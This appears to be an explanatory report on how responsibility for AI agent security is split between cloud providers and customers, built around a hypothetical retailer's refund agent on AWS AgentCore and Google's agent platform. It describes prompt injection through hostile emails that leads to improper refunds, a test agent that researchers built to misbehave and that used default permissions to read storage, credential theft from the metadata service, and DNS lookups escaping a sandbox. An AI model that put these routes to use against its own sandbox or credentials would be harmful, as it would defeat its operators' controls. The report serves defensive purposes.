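Snowflake took longer to change the default. It turned MFA on for password logins in new accounts from October 2024, about four months after it disclosed the attacks. For existing accounts, it planned to block password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the last stage to between August and October 2026, after customers said the original milestones were too complex, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. Trial and reader accounts are exempt.

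Part of the difficulty was that software also logs in with passwords, and a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. Keboola's *Action Required*, a notice from a data company that builds on Snowflake, warned users that older connections would stop working when the last stage reached them, starting September 7, 2026. A provider can set a safe default more easily before customers depend on the unsafe one, because switching later breaks their systems.

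Courts have not settled who was responsible. People whose data was stolen have sued both Snowflake and its customers, and they allege that the "shared responsibility" model makes the companies jointly responsible (US District Court for the District of Montana, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*). In October 2025, the court found that consumers had standing to sue Snowflake (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach*, 2025). It also let negligence claims by Los Angeles parents and students proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). These rulings do not decide whether the claims are right.

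### Surveys on who owns agents

Much of the evidence about who owns AI agents comes from surveys that security companies paid for. One is a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. The Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports which team they named as mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can reach:

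| Main owner of agent access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% |
| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access management team | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% |

The responses show that companies disagree about which team should own AI agent access, but 77% of respondents named one of four teams. The data therefore don't support Aembit's summary, "Almost no one owns AI agent identity", which was based on the 9% who named an identity team. They also don't support the stronger claim in the headline of Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) that nobody at most companies knows who owns it.

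Respondents can name an owner without knowing whether anyone does the work. A third of them did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 15% were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. Responses to a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata, another identity company, were similarly divided, with 39% naming security teams, 32% IT and 13% AI security teams.

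Surveys like these can't detect double ownership. If a security manager and a developer at the same company each named their own team, the survey would count both as clear answers. A researcher would have to ask several teams in one company the same questions, preferably about each duty separately.

A larger survey suggests that some agents may have no owner. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses in January and found that 82% of organisations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% figure counts organisations that had found such agents, not those that still have unknown ones, although the press release's headline said that enterprises "have" them. Still, the security team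 couldn't have been checking an agent before it knew the agent existed.

Requiring both of the retailer's teams to approve every new agent might increase the number of agents that neither team has seen. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, and *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some teams stop asking for permission when approval for a two-week experiment takes a month.

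### The objection that sharing shifts the blame

Critics of shared responsibility think it mainly protects providers. Trent (2026), in *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model*, accepts that customers own their configuration, identities and data, but points out that providers design the settings and defaults customers must use. Providers also earn more when customers adopt services quickly, and each extra security step slows adoption. After a breach, a provider can truthfully say the service behaved as configured, while the customer pays for the repairs and faces the regulators.

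Trent's main example is the breach at the bank Capital One, where a misconfigured firewall and an identity with excessive permissions gave an attacker access to sensitive data stored on AWS. The attack did not compromise AWS's infrastructure, so the failure was mostly Capital One's. Critics, including at least one US senator, asked whether AWS should have made such unsafe configurations harder to create.

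The head of a security company makes the same complaint about AI vendors in Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, writing that they "almost universally" called the flaws the company's researchers reported, including prompt injections, someone else's problem. The article doesn't name the vendors, so the claim is hard to check, but the response it describes resembles AWS's terms for AgentCore, which make the customer responsible for prompt injection.

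Providers reasonably reply that only the customer can make some choices. AWS does not know whether 200 dollars is a sensible limit for this retailer, or which employees should be able to raise it. Trent also acknowledges that strict defaults can block legitimate work, and that unlimited liability for customers' mistakes would probably raise prices. After the Snowflake attacks, Kaustubh Medhe of the security firm Cyble told CIO Dive that placing too much accountability on vendors might weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility.

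This reply works for the refund cap but is much weaker for MFA. Snowflake could require a second proof of identity from people who log in with passwords without knowing anything about a customer's business. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos argued that many organisations will choose the unsafe option whenever they have one, so providers should take it away. Charlie Winckless, a Gartner analyst, took the more moderate position that the client remains accountable and the provider supplies secure defaults.

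Some providers have begun to describe their role differently. Google argues that the classic model "stops short" and prefers "shared fate", and Snowflake now calls its approach a "shared destiny model". The changes providers make matter more than the new names. Snowflake made a substantial one when it decided to block the unsafe logins itself.

Winckless's position seems the most reasonable, provided that customers also get the means to do their part. The customer should make the choices that depend on its business, and the provider should set a safe default and supply settings that work. Before the retailer accepts any duty from AWS's lists, it can ask which setting it would use to perform the duty and which of its employees has permission to change that setting. If there is no such setting, the retailer should record the duty as one it cannot perform, then ask AWS for the setting or limit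 the damage another way, such as with a lower refund cap at the payments company.

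## Identity and permissions

Whether the order system should give the refund agent a record depends on which agent is asking, which shopper it is acting for, and what it has permission to do. A platform can help with all three, but the application team still has to make decisions about each.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* separates the identities involved. The agent has its own entry in a directory, its code runs under an execution role, each call can carry temporary credentials, and the user's identity can travel with the call. AWS recommends using the role to set broad limits, the temporary credentials to set limits for a single operation, and the database or service that holds the data to enforce limits that depend on the user.

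| Question | What AgentCore supplies | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting? | A separate workload identity for each agent runtime | Which callers may use the agent, and whether agents share a role |
| For which user? | A check on signed user tokens | Which login service to trust, and which session belongs to which shopper |
| With what permissions? | The permission system and temporary credentials | What the execution role allows, and what no agent's role may ever allow |

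AgentCore creates the workload identity automatically, so the retailer doesn't have to do anything to answer the first question. But the identity is only a name, so if the application team gives two agents the same execution role, each agent has the permissions needed by both.

### Which user the agent is acting for

A login service can issue a signed token that identifies the user who has logged in. AgentCore checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry date. The retailer chooses which login service to trust and can require particular details in the token, such as the program that requested it.

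A program that calls AgentCore with AWS credentials can attach a plain user-id string to its request, and AgentCore does not verify that string. According to AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, the platform relies on the caller to supply the right value. AgentCore uses the string to find the user's access to outside services, so a wrong value could let the agent act with another user's access.

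AWS lets an application identify its user with either a validated token or a declared string. AWS leaves four controls to customers who use the string: they should let only trusted callers supply it, take its value from an identity they have already verified, log which caller supplied which value, and block it for agents that don't need it. AWS recommends the string only for development, quick trials and companies whose own systems have already established who the user is. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* describes the same choice between a token and a string, so this division of controls is not unique to AWS.

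The signed-token method suits the refund agent poorly, because shoppers send emails and never log in. The backend can prove that it is the retailer's backend, but it can identify the shopper only by the sender's address, and senders can forge addresses. The application team could have the backend reply with a link and ask the shopper to log in before the agent discusses an order. This adds a step for honest shoppers but gives the retailer a signed token to pass on.

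### How one shopper could see another's order

Even a verified user can end up in the wrong session. Suppose a developer made the backend use a single session for the whole support mailbox for testing, and nobody changed it before launch. At 10:00 Ana writes about a broken lamp, and the agent looks up her order, including her address. At 10:05 Ben writes, "Where is my order?" The backend sends his email to the same session, which is still running because it has been idle for less than 15 minutes. If the harness has kept the conversation, the model now has Ana's order in its context and may tell Ben about her lamp or give him her address.

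The retailer put two users in the same session. There was no attack, and AWS's isolation worked as promised by keeping that session separate from all others. AWS leaves the customer's backend to map users to sessions and apply rules such as a maximum number of sessions per user.

For the refund agent, the backend would have to create a new session ID for each shopper, record which shopper it belongs to, and check that match whenever another email arrives. The matrix should name the team that maintains the backend, which may not be the team that wrote the agent. A tester can easily check the control by sending emails from two invented shoppers and confirming that the second cannot learn anything about the first.

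Even with correct sessions, the agent may still be able to look up any order, so Ben could see Ana's order by mentioning its number, by mistake or on purpose. The application team could filter the results in code, but AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this as a single point of failure. A bug or a successful prompt injection would expose every record the agent's broad credentials can reach.

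AWS's alternative moves the decision to the database. In its example, employees in Sales and Finance share one agent, but each department may see only its own records:

1. The login service puts the employee's department into a signed token.
2. The agent exchanges the token for temporary credentials, valid for 15 minutes, that carry the department as a tag.
3. The database's permission rule allows those credentials to read only the rows filed under that department.

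The agent's own role has no access to the table, so a manipulated agent still can't read the other department's rows. The retailer could restrict access by customer number instead of department. Its order system would then block an agent acting for Ben from reading Ana's order, whatever request the model generates.

When an agent searches a Bedrock knowledge base (a store of searchable documents), AWS's permission system cannot check the filter that limits the search to one department, so the agent's code has to apply it. AWS suggests separate knowledge bases where customers need stricter isolation. For outside services, AgentCore can exchange the user's token for one that the service accepts. AWS demonstrates this with the sales software Salesforce, which then applies its own access rules.

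The user's identity can also get lost between the agent and a tool. Teleport, a company that sells access management, reports that AgentCore's gateway checks a user's token and then drops it, so the tool doesn't receive the user's identity unless the team adds a small program to pass the details along. With the managed harness, AWS does carry the user's identity through to the tools if callers log in with signed tokens. A team that has verified its users therefore still needs to check whether their identity reaches the order system.

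### The confused deputy and the execution role

The refund agent can become a confused deputy, misusing its authority on someone else's behalf, even without a hostile email. Suppose a marketing employee may call the refund agent but may not open the order system. If the agent's role can read every order, the employee can ask the agent for order details. The order system allows the request because it comes from the refund agent, which has permission.

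AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that an agent's execution role should have "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it". A marketing employee, for example, would then gain no extra access by going through the agent.

The rule helps less with shoppers. Only the backend calls the refund agent, so the retailer complies if the backend could read the same orders and issue the same refunds as the agent. The shoppers whose emails the backend passes on have none of those permissions, and the rule does not cover them. A retailer could even comply by giving the backend more permissions, which would increase the risk. The rule sensibly limits what employees and other programs can gain from an agent, but protecting shoppers from each other depends on the database checks above.

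It also leaves out people who can change an agent without being able to call it. Anyone who can replace the refund agent's code can make it do whatever its role allows. So can anyone who can run commands inside its session, since code there can obtain the role's credentials. AWS warns that not everyone who may call an agent should be able to run commands in it. The retailer would do well to apply the privilege rule to all three groups.

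Another version of the problem involves AWS itself, because its AgentCore service takes on the retailer's execution role to run the agent and also takes on the roles of many other customers. AWS supplies conditions that restrict the role to requests from a named account and a named agent, but the customer has to add them to the role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role.

The internal platform team is well placed to set two more limits. A permission boundary caps what a role can do, even if the application team later edits the role's policies. If the refund agent's role allowed it to delete orders but the boundary did not, AWS would refuse the deletion. Organisation-wide policies can forbid actions in every account that runs agents. The application team should still write the role, because it knows which permissions the agent needs.

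Roles tend to accumulate permissions. AWS describes a common pattern in which an agent hits an access error, someone adds a permission to clear it, and nobody later removes the permission. AWS recommends generating a narrower policy from logs of what the agent has done, then reviewing permissions every quarter. Teams need to use some judgement when reading the logs, because an agent that made no refunds to foreign cards in a month may still have to make one later.

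### Default permissions on Vertex AI and AgentCore

All of this assumes that the customer wrote the agent's permissions, but the provider may have written them. In the first four months of 2026, two security firms published three reports on default permissions that were far broader than an agent needed. The reports describe tests by researchers, not attacks on real customers, and both firms sell products that find this kind of weakness. Neither Google nor AWS appears to have denied that the permissions were this broad.

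Google's Vertex AI, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, hosts agents much as AgentCore does. By default, an agent's code runs as a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so that its service can act inside a customer's project. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security firm XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found two failures to separate people's permissions from those of service agents.

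On the service that hosts agents, a person with permission to update an agent could gain the service agent's access to chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files. In Ray on Vertex AI, a service for large computing jobs, a person with the read-only "Viewer" role could get full control of a cluster's main machine and from there use another service agent to read and write the project's data.

Google replied that the services were "working as intended", although it passed the report to its product team to decide whether they needed a fix. That answer is partly reasonable for the hosting service, because permission to update an agent always includes the power to misuse whatever the agent can do, so customers have to grant it carefully. The answer is much harder to defend for Ray, because a manager who gives a colleague a role called "Viewer" would not expect it to include control of a machine.

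In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the same service agent for hosted agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that a test agent the researchers built to misbehave could use the default permissions to read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The test agent could also download Google's own container images from private repositories.

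Unit 42 also found that the agent's access tokens covered an unnecessarily wide range of Google services, including Gmail and Drive, and that customers could not narrow that range. Narrowing it was therefore Google's duty. The agent still couldn't read anyone's email, because that required a further permission that Google does not grant by default.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and service agents the platform uses. It advised customers to replace the default with their own service account and confirmed that the service agent could not alter the images Google uses in production. Google also changed the deployment process that Unit 42 had used.

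The default remained in place after both reports. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still listed the shared service agent as the identity that agents use unless the customer chooses another, although it recommended a separate identity for each agent. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record no change to that default between late June and October 21, 2026.

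AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit could create an agent's execution role automatically, and Unit 42 found that those roles granted permissions across the whole AWS account. An agent with such a role could read and change other agents' memories, download any container image in the account, call any other agent and use any code interpreter (a sandbox for running code, which may have wider permissions than the agent). SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* dates Unit 42's report to April 8, 2026, nearly five months after Unit 42 told AWS about the problem.

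AWS agreed that the roles did not follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. It has also moved new projects to another tool, the AgentCore CLI, as AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains. But AWS gives the same warning about the policies that the CLI creates, which grant broad access and are meant for development and testing.

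| Default | Who set it | What customers could do | Provider's reply | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service agent for hosted agents | Google | Use their own account; limit who can update agents | "Working as intended", then advice to use a custom account | Documentation and deployment process, but not the default identity |
| Viewer access to Ray clusters | Google | Take the permission away from people who only need to read | "Working as intended" | Google's product team was to consider a fix |
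| Roles from the AgentCore toolkit | AWS | Write a narrower role | Not for production | A warning, and a newer tool that carries the same warning |

In all three cases, the provider set the default and the customer was responsible for replacing it. Customers could easily have missed this responsibility. Google's service agents work in the background, so a team may not know that its agent has one. The toolkit's role is visible in the customer's own account, but a role that allows too much produces no errors, so the refund agent would have worked as expected with it on launch day.

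Providers have a fair argument for broad defaults in a tool for beginners, who may give up if their first agent can't start. But a warning is a weak safeguard, because it works only if the person who launches the agent has read it. If the retailer's application team had used the toolkit in an account shared with other teams, a shopper who tricked the refund agent might also have reached the agents of teams that never chose the toolkit. The internal platform team can prevent this by refusing to release any agent whose role applies to the whole account, or by giving each application its own account.

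### An identity for each agent

Google's newer product can give an agent narrower default permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a customer can request a separate identity when creating an agent. The agent then starts with permission to write logs and call models, and it can reach only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. The customer must grant any other permissions.

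Unlike ordinary service accounts, these identities are not shared between programs by default, and Google Cloud does not let other accounts impersonate them or developers create long-lived keys for them. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to the place where the agent runs, so a stolen token should not work elsewhere. Customers can turn this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it.

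If the customer has enabled logging, the logs also record both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it acts alone. An investigator could then tell whether the refund agent opened an order on Ben's behalf or on its own authority.

The customer can still undo much of the benefit of giving each agent its own identity. Google lets administrators grant a permission to every agent in a project or organisation with a single rule. It suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, and using narrow grants for sensitive data. If an administrator used a broad rule for the order database, the separate identities would make the logs clearer but would not limit which of the agents under that rule could access the database.

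Microsoft's agent identity product is Entra Agent ID. Foundry creates an identity for each hosted agent at deployment, so customers do not have to request one.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that judges photographs of broken goods, and the refund agent calls it. The photo agent has to verify that the refund agent is calling, and it may need to identify the shopper the photograph belongs to. If it has wider permissions than the refund agent, it can also become a confused deputy. The toolkit's roles created this risk by letting an agent with harmless duties call a more powerful one.

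A team can also use delegation to reduce risk. Google describes a system for warranty claims in which a coordinating agent reads and sorts each case, then calls specialised agents to do the rest. The coordinator has no access to personal information or financial records. The retailer could split its refund agent in the same way, so that the agent reading emails has no access to orders or payments, and a separate agent pays refunds without seeing any emails.

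Splitting the work between two agents would keep a hostile email away from the agent that holds the payment permission. The first agent could still pass on a false claim, so the paying agent would itself have to check every request against the retailer's order record. Without that check, a hostile email could still lead to an improper payment.

Providers now sell controls over which agents may call each other. Google made its access policies for traffic between agents, and between agents and tools, generally available on August 31, 2026. These policies can allow or deny a call based on conditions such as the tool's name, and customers can run a policy in test mode before enforcing it. On AgentCore, an agent that accepts signed tokens can require requests to come through a particular gateway. At launch, AWS supported only gateways in that setting, so the photo agent could not use it to name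 the refund agent directly.

If the refund agent uses AWS credentials, the photo agent's owner can name the refund agent's role in a policy attached to the photo agent. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* applies this method to an agent shared by two companies, one of which may call it only from its own private network. When the caller is in a different account, AWS refuses the call unless policies on the caller's role, the agent and the agent's endpoint all allow it.

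That arrangement is tedious to set up, but it exposes a duty that neither team has taken on. If either team forgets its policy, the photo agent doesn't answer and someone finds out the same day. A mistake in session mapping doesn't show up this way, because a backend that puts Ana and Ben in one session still returns answers to both.

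## Credentials

The refund agent needs temporary credentials, which AWS issues for its execution role, to use the retailer's cloud resources. To pay refunds, it also needs a credential from the payments company, which may be a short-lived token or a key that works until someone revokes it.

| Step | Execution role's credentials | Payments token or key |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | AWS, for a role the retailer wrote | Payments company, at the retailer's request |
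| Storage | AWS | Retailer, which can use AWS's vault |
| Delivery to the agent | AWS, through the metadata service | AWS if the retailer uses the vault, otherwise the retailer |
| Use | Application team's code | Application team's code or the gateway |
| Rotation | AWS | Retailer and payments company |
| Revocation | Retailer | Payments company, usually at the retailer's request |

### The metadata service

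A metadata service is a local address inside a virtual machine where code can get the machine's temporary credentials. AgentCore has one in every microVM. When the refund agent's code needs to read a file from the retailer's cloud storage, it fetches the role's credentials from this address and signs its request with them. Developers don't have to put a password in the code, and a stolen credential soon expires.

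The service gives the same credentials to every program inside the machine, including the harness, a software package the team downloaded and a script the model has just written. AWS warns that any code or actor in the machine can obtain them, whichever network setting the customer chooses.

The retailer can still limit what the credentials allow, mainly by giving the role only the permissions it needs. In October 2026, AWS added a way for one role policy to restrict each session to its own data, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Under such a policy, code that took the credentials from Ben's session could not use them to open files from Ana's session. The feature works only on the newer version of the platform.

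### Capital One and the session token

An outsider may be able to reach a metadata service without running code on the machine if an application there has a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which lets the outsider make the application send requests for them. The metadata service responds as usual because the request comes from inside the machine.

In the 2019 Capital One breach, the bank's misconfigured firewall passed requests from the attacker, a former AWS employee, to the metadata service, which returned credentials for a role with excessive permissions. Prosecutors said the attacker accessed the accounts of more than 30 AWS customers and downloaded personal information on more than 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (2022).

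AWS's security chief blamed Capital One's firewall and said AWS gave customers clear guidance on server-side request forgery (SSRF). According to American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach*, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Google and Microsoft had already addressed the flaw in their own clouds. The senators wrote that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

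A US bank regulator, the OCC (2020), fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly. The OCC supervises banks, so its penalty doesn't settle what AWS owed its customers. Capital One controlled the firewall and the role, but only AWS could change how the metadata service answered requests.

AWS released the second version of its instance metadata service in November 2019. In this version, a program first sends a special request to open a session and receives a secret token. It must then include the token whenever it asks for credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that most misconfigured firewalls do not pass on the kind of request that opens a session. By default, the reply containing the token also can't travel beyond the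 machine.

AWS left both versions on by default. It described the first as "fully secure" and let customers choose, although it recommended the second for added security. Four years later, InfoQ (2023) reported that new AWS virtual machine types would support only the second version, but customers could still enable the first during their transition.

### The default on AgentCore

AgentCore became generally available in October 2025. In November, Unit 42 told AWS that AgentCore's metadata service gave out credentials without requiring a session token, which AWS had introduced almost six years before AgentCore's general release.

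Unit 42 called the missing MMDSv2 requirement a "critical security regression", while Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* rates it a medium risk. The danger depends on the agent, because an outsider would first need an SSRF flaw in the agent's code or tools. Such a flaw is more likely if the agent can open any web address it receives. Unit 42 did not report an attack on a customer. It also acknowledged that the token MMDSv2 requires makes little difference in a code interpreter, where code can request its own token.

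| Period | What AWS did | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 14, 2026 | Accepted requests without a token | Avoid SSRF flaws and keep the role narrow |
| From February 14, 2026 | Required the token for new agents and supplied a setting for older ones | Turn on the setting for each older agent |
| From June 30, 2026 | Rejected calls to any agent without the setting | Turn on the setting or lose the agent |

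Until February, customers could not alter the managed environment themselves, so AWS was responsible for both the default and the means of changing it. AWS then fixed the default for new agents and gave the owners of older agents a new responsibility.

They could easily have missed it. If the retailer had launched its refund agent in December 2025, the agent would have worked normally throughout the spring with the weaker version still on. After June 30, the retailer's backend would have received an error and shoppers' emails would have gone unanswered. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* says to fix this by updating the agent's settings. A team with a separate endpoint for live use may also have to point it to the agent's updated version.

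Breaking an agent is a harsh way to tell its owner about a setting, but it makes it likely that someone will take responsibility for it. AWS made the token compulsory for AgentCore agents about seven and a half months after Unit 42's report. That was quick compared with the older service, perhaps because a new product had fewer old programs to break.

The June deadline applied to agents, not to AgentCore's separate browser and code interpreter tools. Unit 42 reported that these tools accepted both versions by default after the February change, except in accounts that had never used AgentCore's microVMs.

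### Who can reach the execution role

The session token does not protect against someone who can run commands inside the microVM, because those commands can request a token like any other program there. AWS added a feature for running commands in the microVM in March 2026.

BeyondTrust, which sells access management, examined who could use this feature. Its *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that anyone with permission to run commands in an agent's session can obtain the credentials for the agent's role. These commands bypass the model and its guardrails. An employee with this permission could therefore use the refund agent's role to read order records directly, even if the agent's instructions forbade it.

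AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission, as does any policy that allows every AgentCore action. If the retailer had given its developers such a policy in January, the developers would have become able to run commands in March without anyone editing their permissions.

The finding applies only to agents whose callers log in with AWS credentials, since agents that require signed user tokens reject these commands. The employee also gains only the access the role allows.

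AWS considers this access intended and leaves customers to restrict who can run commands. That is reasonable because an administrator should expect a policy called "full access" to include nearly everything, but it is less reasonable for a retailer that chose the policy before the feature existed.

BeyondTrust recommends forbidding the permission across the organisation, with a short list of exceptions. The internal platform team would have to apply this restriction. The application team could also run the refund agent's spreadsheet calculations in a code interpreter with no execution role, which BeyondTrust says leaves no credentials there to steal. The agent's own microVM must still have a role because AgentCore requires one.

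### Storing the payments credential

The simplest way to give the agent a payments key is to put it in an environment variable, a setting that the agent's code can read while it runs. Other code in the session can usually read it too, and anyone who copies the key can use it from elsewhere unless the payments company restricts it by location. If several programs share the key, the payments company can't tell which of them issued a refund. Cancelling the key also breaks everything else that uses it, as the blog Barking Iguana points out.

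AgentCore's alternative is a token vault, which encrypts credentials and keeps them outside the session. When the agent needs to pay a refund, its code requests a credential from the vault and proves the agent's workload identity. According to AWS, the vault checks every request independently, even those from callers in the same trusted environment, to protect users' data from malicious or faulty agent code.

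The benefit depends on which credentials the payments company accepts. If it supports OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens, the vault can keep the long-term secret and give the agent only a short-lived token. If it accepts only a plain API key, the key is the long-term secret, and the agent's code can keep a copy after the call. The retailer can avoid this by having AgentCore's gateway add the key to the request, so the key never enters the session.

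A vault doesn't stop the agent from misusing a token it is allowed to have. If a hostile email causes the refund agent to pay a false claim, the vault will still release the token because the request comes from an authorized agent.

### Acting for a user or for the retailer

AgentCore can obtain OAuth tokens under two main types of grant, which AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* calls user-delegated access and machine-to-machine authentication. With user-delegated access, a person authorizes the agent to use their account at an outside service. With machine-to-machine authentication, the agent logs in as itself, without user involvement.

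The refund agent needs an autonomous grant for payments because refunds come out of the retailer's account, which shoppers have no authority over. The retailer decides how much the grant allows. The payments company will see the same agent behind every refund, so the application team has to record which shopper each refund was for.

A user-delegated grant would suit a feature that adds a parcel collection to Ana's calendar. Ana would decide whether to allow access and could later withdraw it through the calendar service. In September 2026, AWS added a hosted page where users can review and approve such requests, but the retailer still has to decide which permissions the agent asks for.

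AWS advises customers to keep the two types of credential separate. If the agent used a single company-wide credential for every shopper's calendar, Ana's refusal would not change what the agent could reach.

### Rotation

AWS automatically replaces the execution role's credentials, which makes a stolen copy less useful, but hostile code still running in the session can collect the replacement. The problem could last longer on AgentCore's shared virtual machines, where AWS also refreshes credentials periodically and sessions can run for up to 14 days, according to InfoQ (2026).

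The payments key does not rotate unless someone arranges it. The payments company has to issue a new key, the retailer has to store it, and someone has to cancel the old one after checking that refunds work.

A key stored in an environment variable is hard to replace at the right time, because a running session keeps the version of the agent it started with, for up to eight hours on a microVM. If the payments company cancels the old key immediately, agents in those sessions may be unable to pay refunds, but if it waits for the sessions to end, the old key stays usable for hours. Code that fetches the key from the vault before each call can pick up the new one without waiting for a new session.

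Since June 2026, customers have been able to keep the vault's secrets in their own AWS Secrets Manager account and set up automatic rotation there. The retailer still has to make sure the payments company accepts each new secret. In July, AWS added a method that doesn't use a shared secret, which works only with outside services that support it. The agent proves its identity with a digital signature, and the private key never leaves AWS's key management service.

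### Revocation

The fastest way to stop the agent from paying refunds may be to block the payments tool at the gateway. In August 2026, AWS introduced rate limits that customers can set to zero to block a particular caller or tool, and says changes take effect within 30 seconds. But AWS designed the limits to let requests through if the limiter has a temporary fault. The block also leaves the payments credential valid, so a thief could still use it outside the gateway.

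| What the retailer wants to stop | Who can stop it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Refund calls through the gateway | The retailer's gateway administrator | Within 30 seconds |
| Leaked role credentials | Anyone at the retailer who can edit the role | Once the new policy takes effect |
| A leaked payments token | Payments company | On cancellation if supported, otherwise at expiry |
| A leaked payments key | Payments company, often through the retailer's account settings | On cancellation |

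If a role's credentials leak, the retailer can remove permissions from the role. AWS checks a role's current permissions on each request, so the change also applies to credentials already issued. But it affects every session that uses the role, so the agent would also stop looking up orders for honest shoppers.

An administrator can instead make AWS refuse only credentials issued before a chosen time. The retailer should first close any session that contains hostile code, because that code could otherwise obtain new credentials. Credentials already copied out of the microVM remain valid after the session closes, until they expire or the role's policy blocks them.

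Since March 2026, AgentCore has cached authentication tokens for their full 30-minute lifetime to make calls faster. A cached token may therefore still work after a team withdraws an agent's access, so the team should test this before assuming that the agent has stopped.

Cancelling the payments key could take longest if only the retailer's finance department can log in to the payments company's account. The application team might discover the leak at three in the morning and have nobody to call until nine. The retailer can measure this delay in advance by asking whoever is on call to cancel a test key at night and timing how long test refunds take to fail.

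## Network access

Network controls limit where hostile code can send a payments key or a shopper's address that it copies from the refund agent's session. These controls matter most for order records, because the retailer can't cancel a leaked address the way it can cancel a leaked key.

AWS runs the physical network and keeps its customers' traffic separate. The retailer can build a private network on top of it, with its own rules about what traffic may leave it. AWS defines what each network mode does, and the retailer chooses a mode for each agent and tool.

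| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical network and isolation | Carries traffic and separates customers | AWS |
| Network mode | Determines which of the layers below apply | AWS defines the modes; the application team would usually pick one |
| Private network and routes | Give traffic a path to the internet, or no path | Internal platform team |
| Security groups | List the connections an agent may make | Internal platform team, told by the application team what the agent needs |
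| Private endpoints | Each lead to one AWS service without crossing the internet | Internal platform team |
| Name-lookup filter | Limits which internet names the agent can look up | Internal platform team |

The last layer, control over domain name system (DNS) lookups, is easy to forget. Before the refund agent connects to the payments company, it looks up the company's name in DNS to get a numerical address. Most network controls act only on the connection that follows. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* states that security groups and AWS's Network Firewall do not apply to lookups that go through AWS's own resolver, the service that answers them. The resolver may pass a lookup on to a server run by whoever owns the name, so information in the lookup can leave the network even if the agent never opens a connection.

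### The three modes

AgentCore has public, sandbox and private-network modes. AWS calls the last one VPC ("virtual private cloud") mode. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) tested all three on code interpreters in AWS's Frankfurt region on April 26, 2026. The table combines those results with AWS's descriptions.

| Mode | Outside connections | Name lookups | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
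| Public | Anywhere | Any name | Nobody |
| Sandbox | Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service | AWS names only, since April 2026 | AWS, and the customer can't adjust them |
| Private network | Only where the customer's routes, endpoints and security groups allow | Any name, until the customer adds a filter | Customer |

Sandbox mode exists only for the code interpreter. For the agent itself, AWS's *NetworkConfiguration* lists only the public and private-network modes.

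AWS runs the managed harness on the public network unless the customer changes the setting. If the retailer left the default in place, code in the refund agent's session could read the execution role's credentials and contact any address on the internet. AWS warns that callers who can change the harness's model settings could redirect a model request, along with the session's credentials, to an address of their choice. It suggests restricting the harness's network access, among other remedies.

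The code interpreter has no default network mode, so AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* requires the customer to choose one. A team can skip this step by using a ready-made interpreter, which AWS's *Resource management* describes as having the "most restrictive options". But Gebala noticed that the ready-made interpreter is missing from the list that audit scripts retrieve, so the internal platform team could check everything on that list and still miss the interpreter the refund agent uses.

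Private-network mode also leaves the agent's public address reachable, although AWS still checks callers' logins, according to AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. To block outside requests, the retailer has to attach a policy to the agent that accepts requests only from the network where its backend runs. It can then add a private endpoint so that the backend's requests never cross the internet. A team that chose private-network mode to block outside callers would see no error if it skipped both steps.

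### A sandbox with "complete isolation"

The refund agent's spreadsheet work seems well suited to a sandbox, since calculating the share of a delivery that arrived broken doesn't require the internet. AWS originally described sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that researchers found in September 2025 that code in the sandbox could still look up external domain names. Unit 42 found the same thing and reported it to AWS in November.

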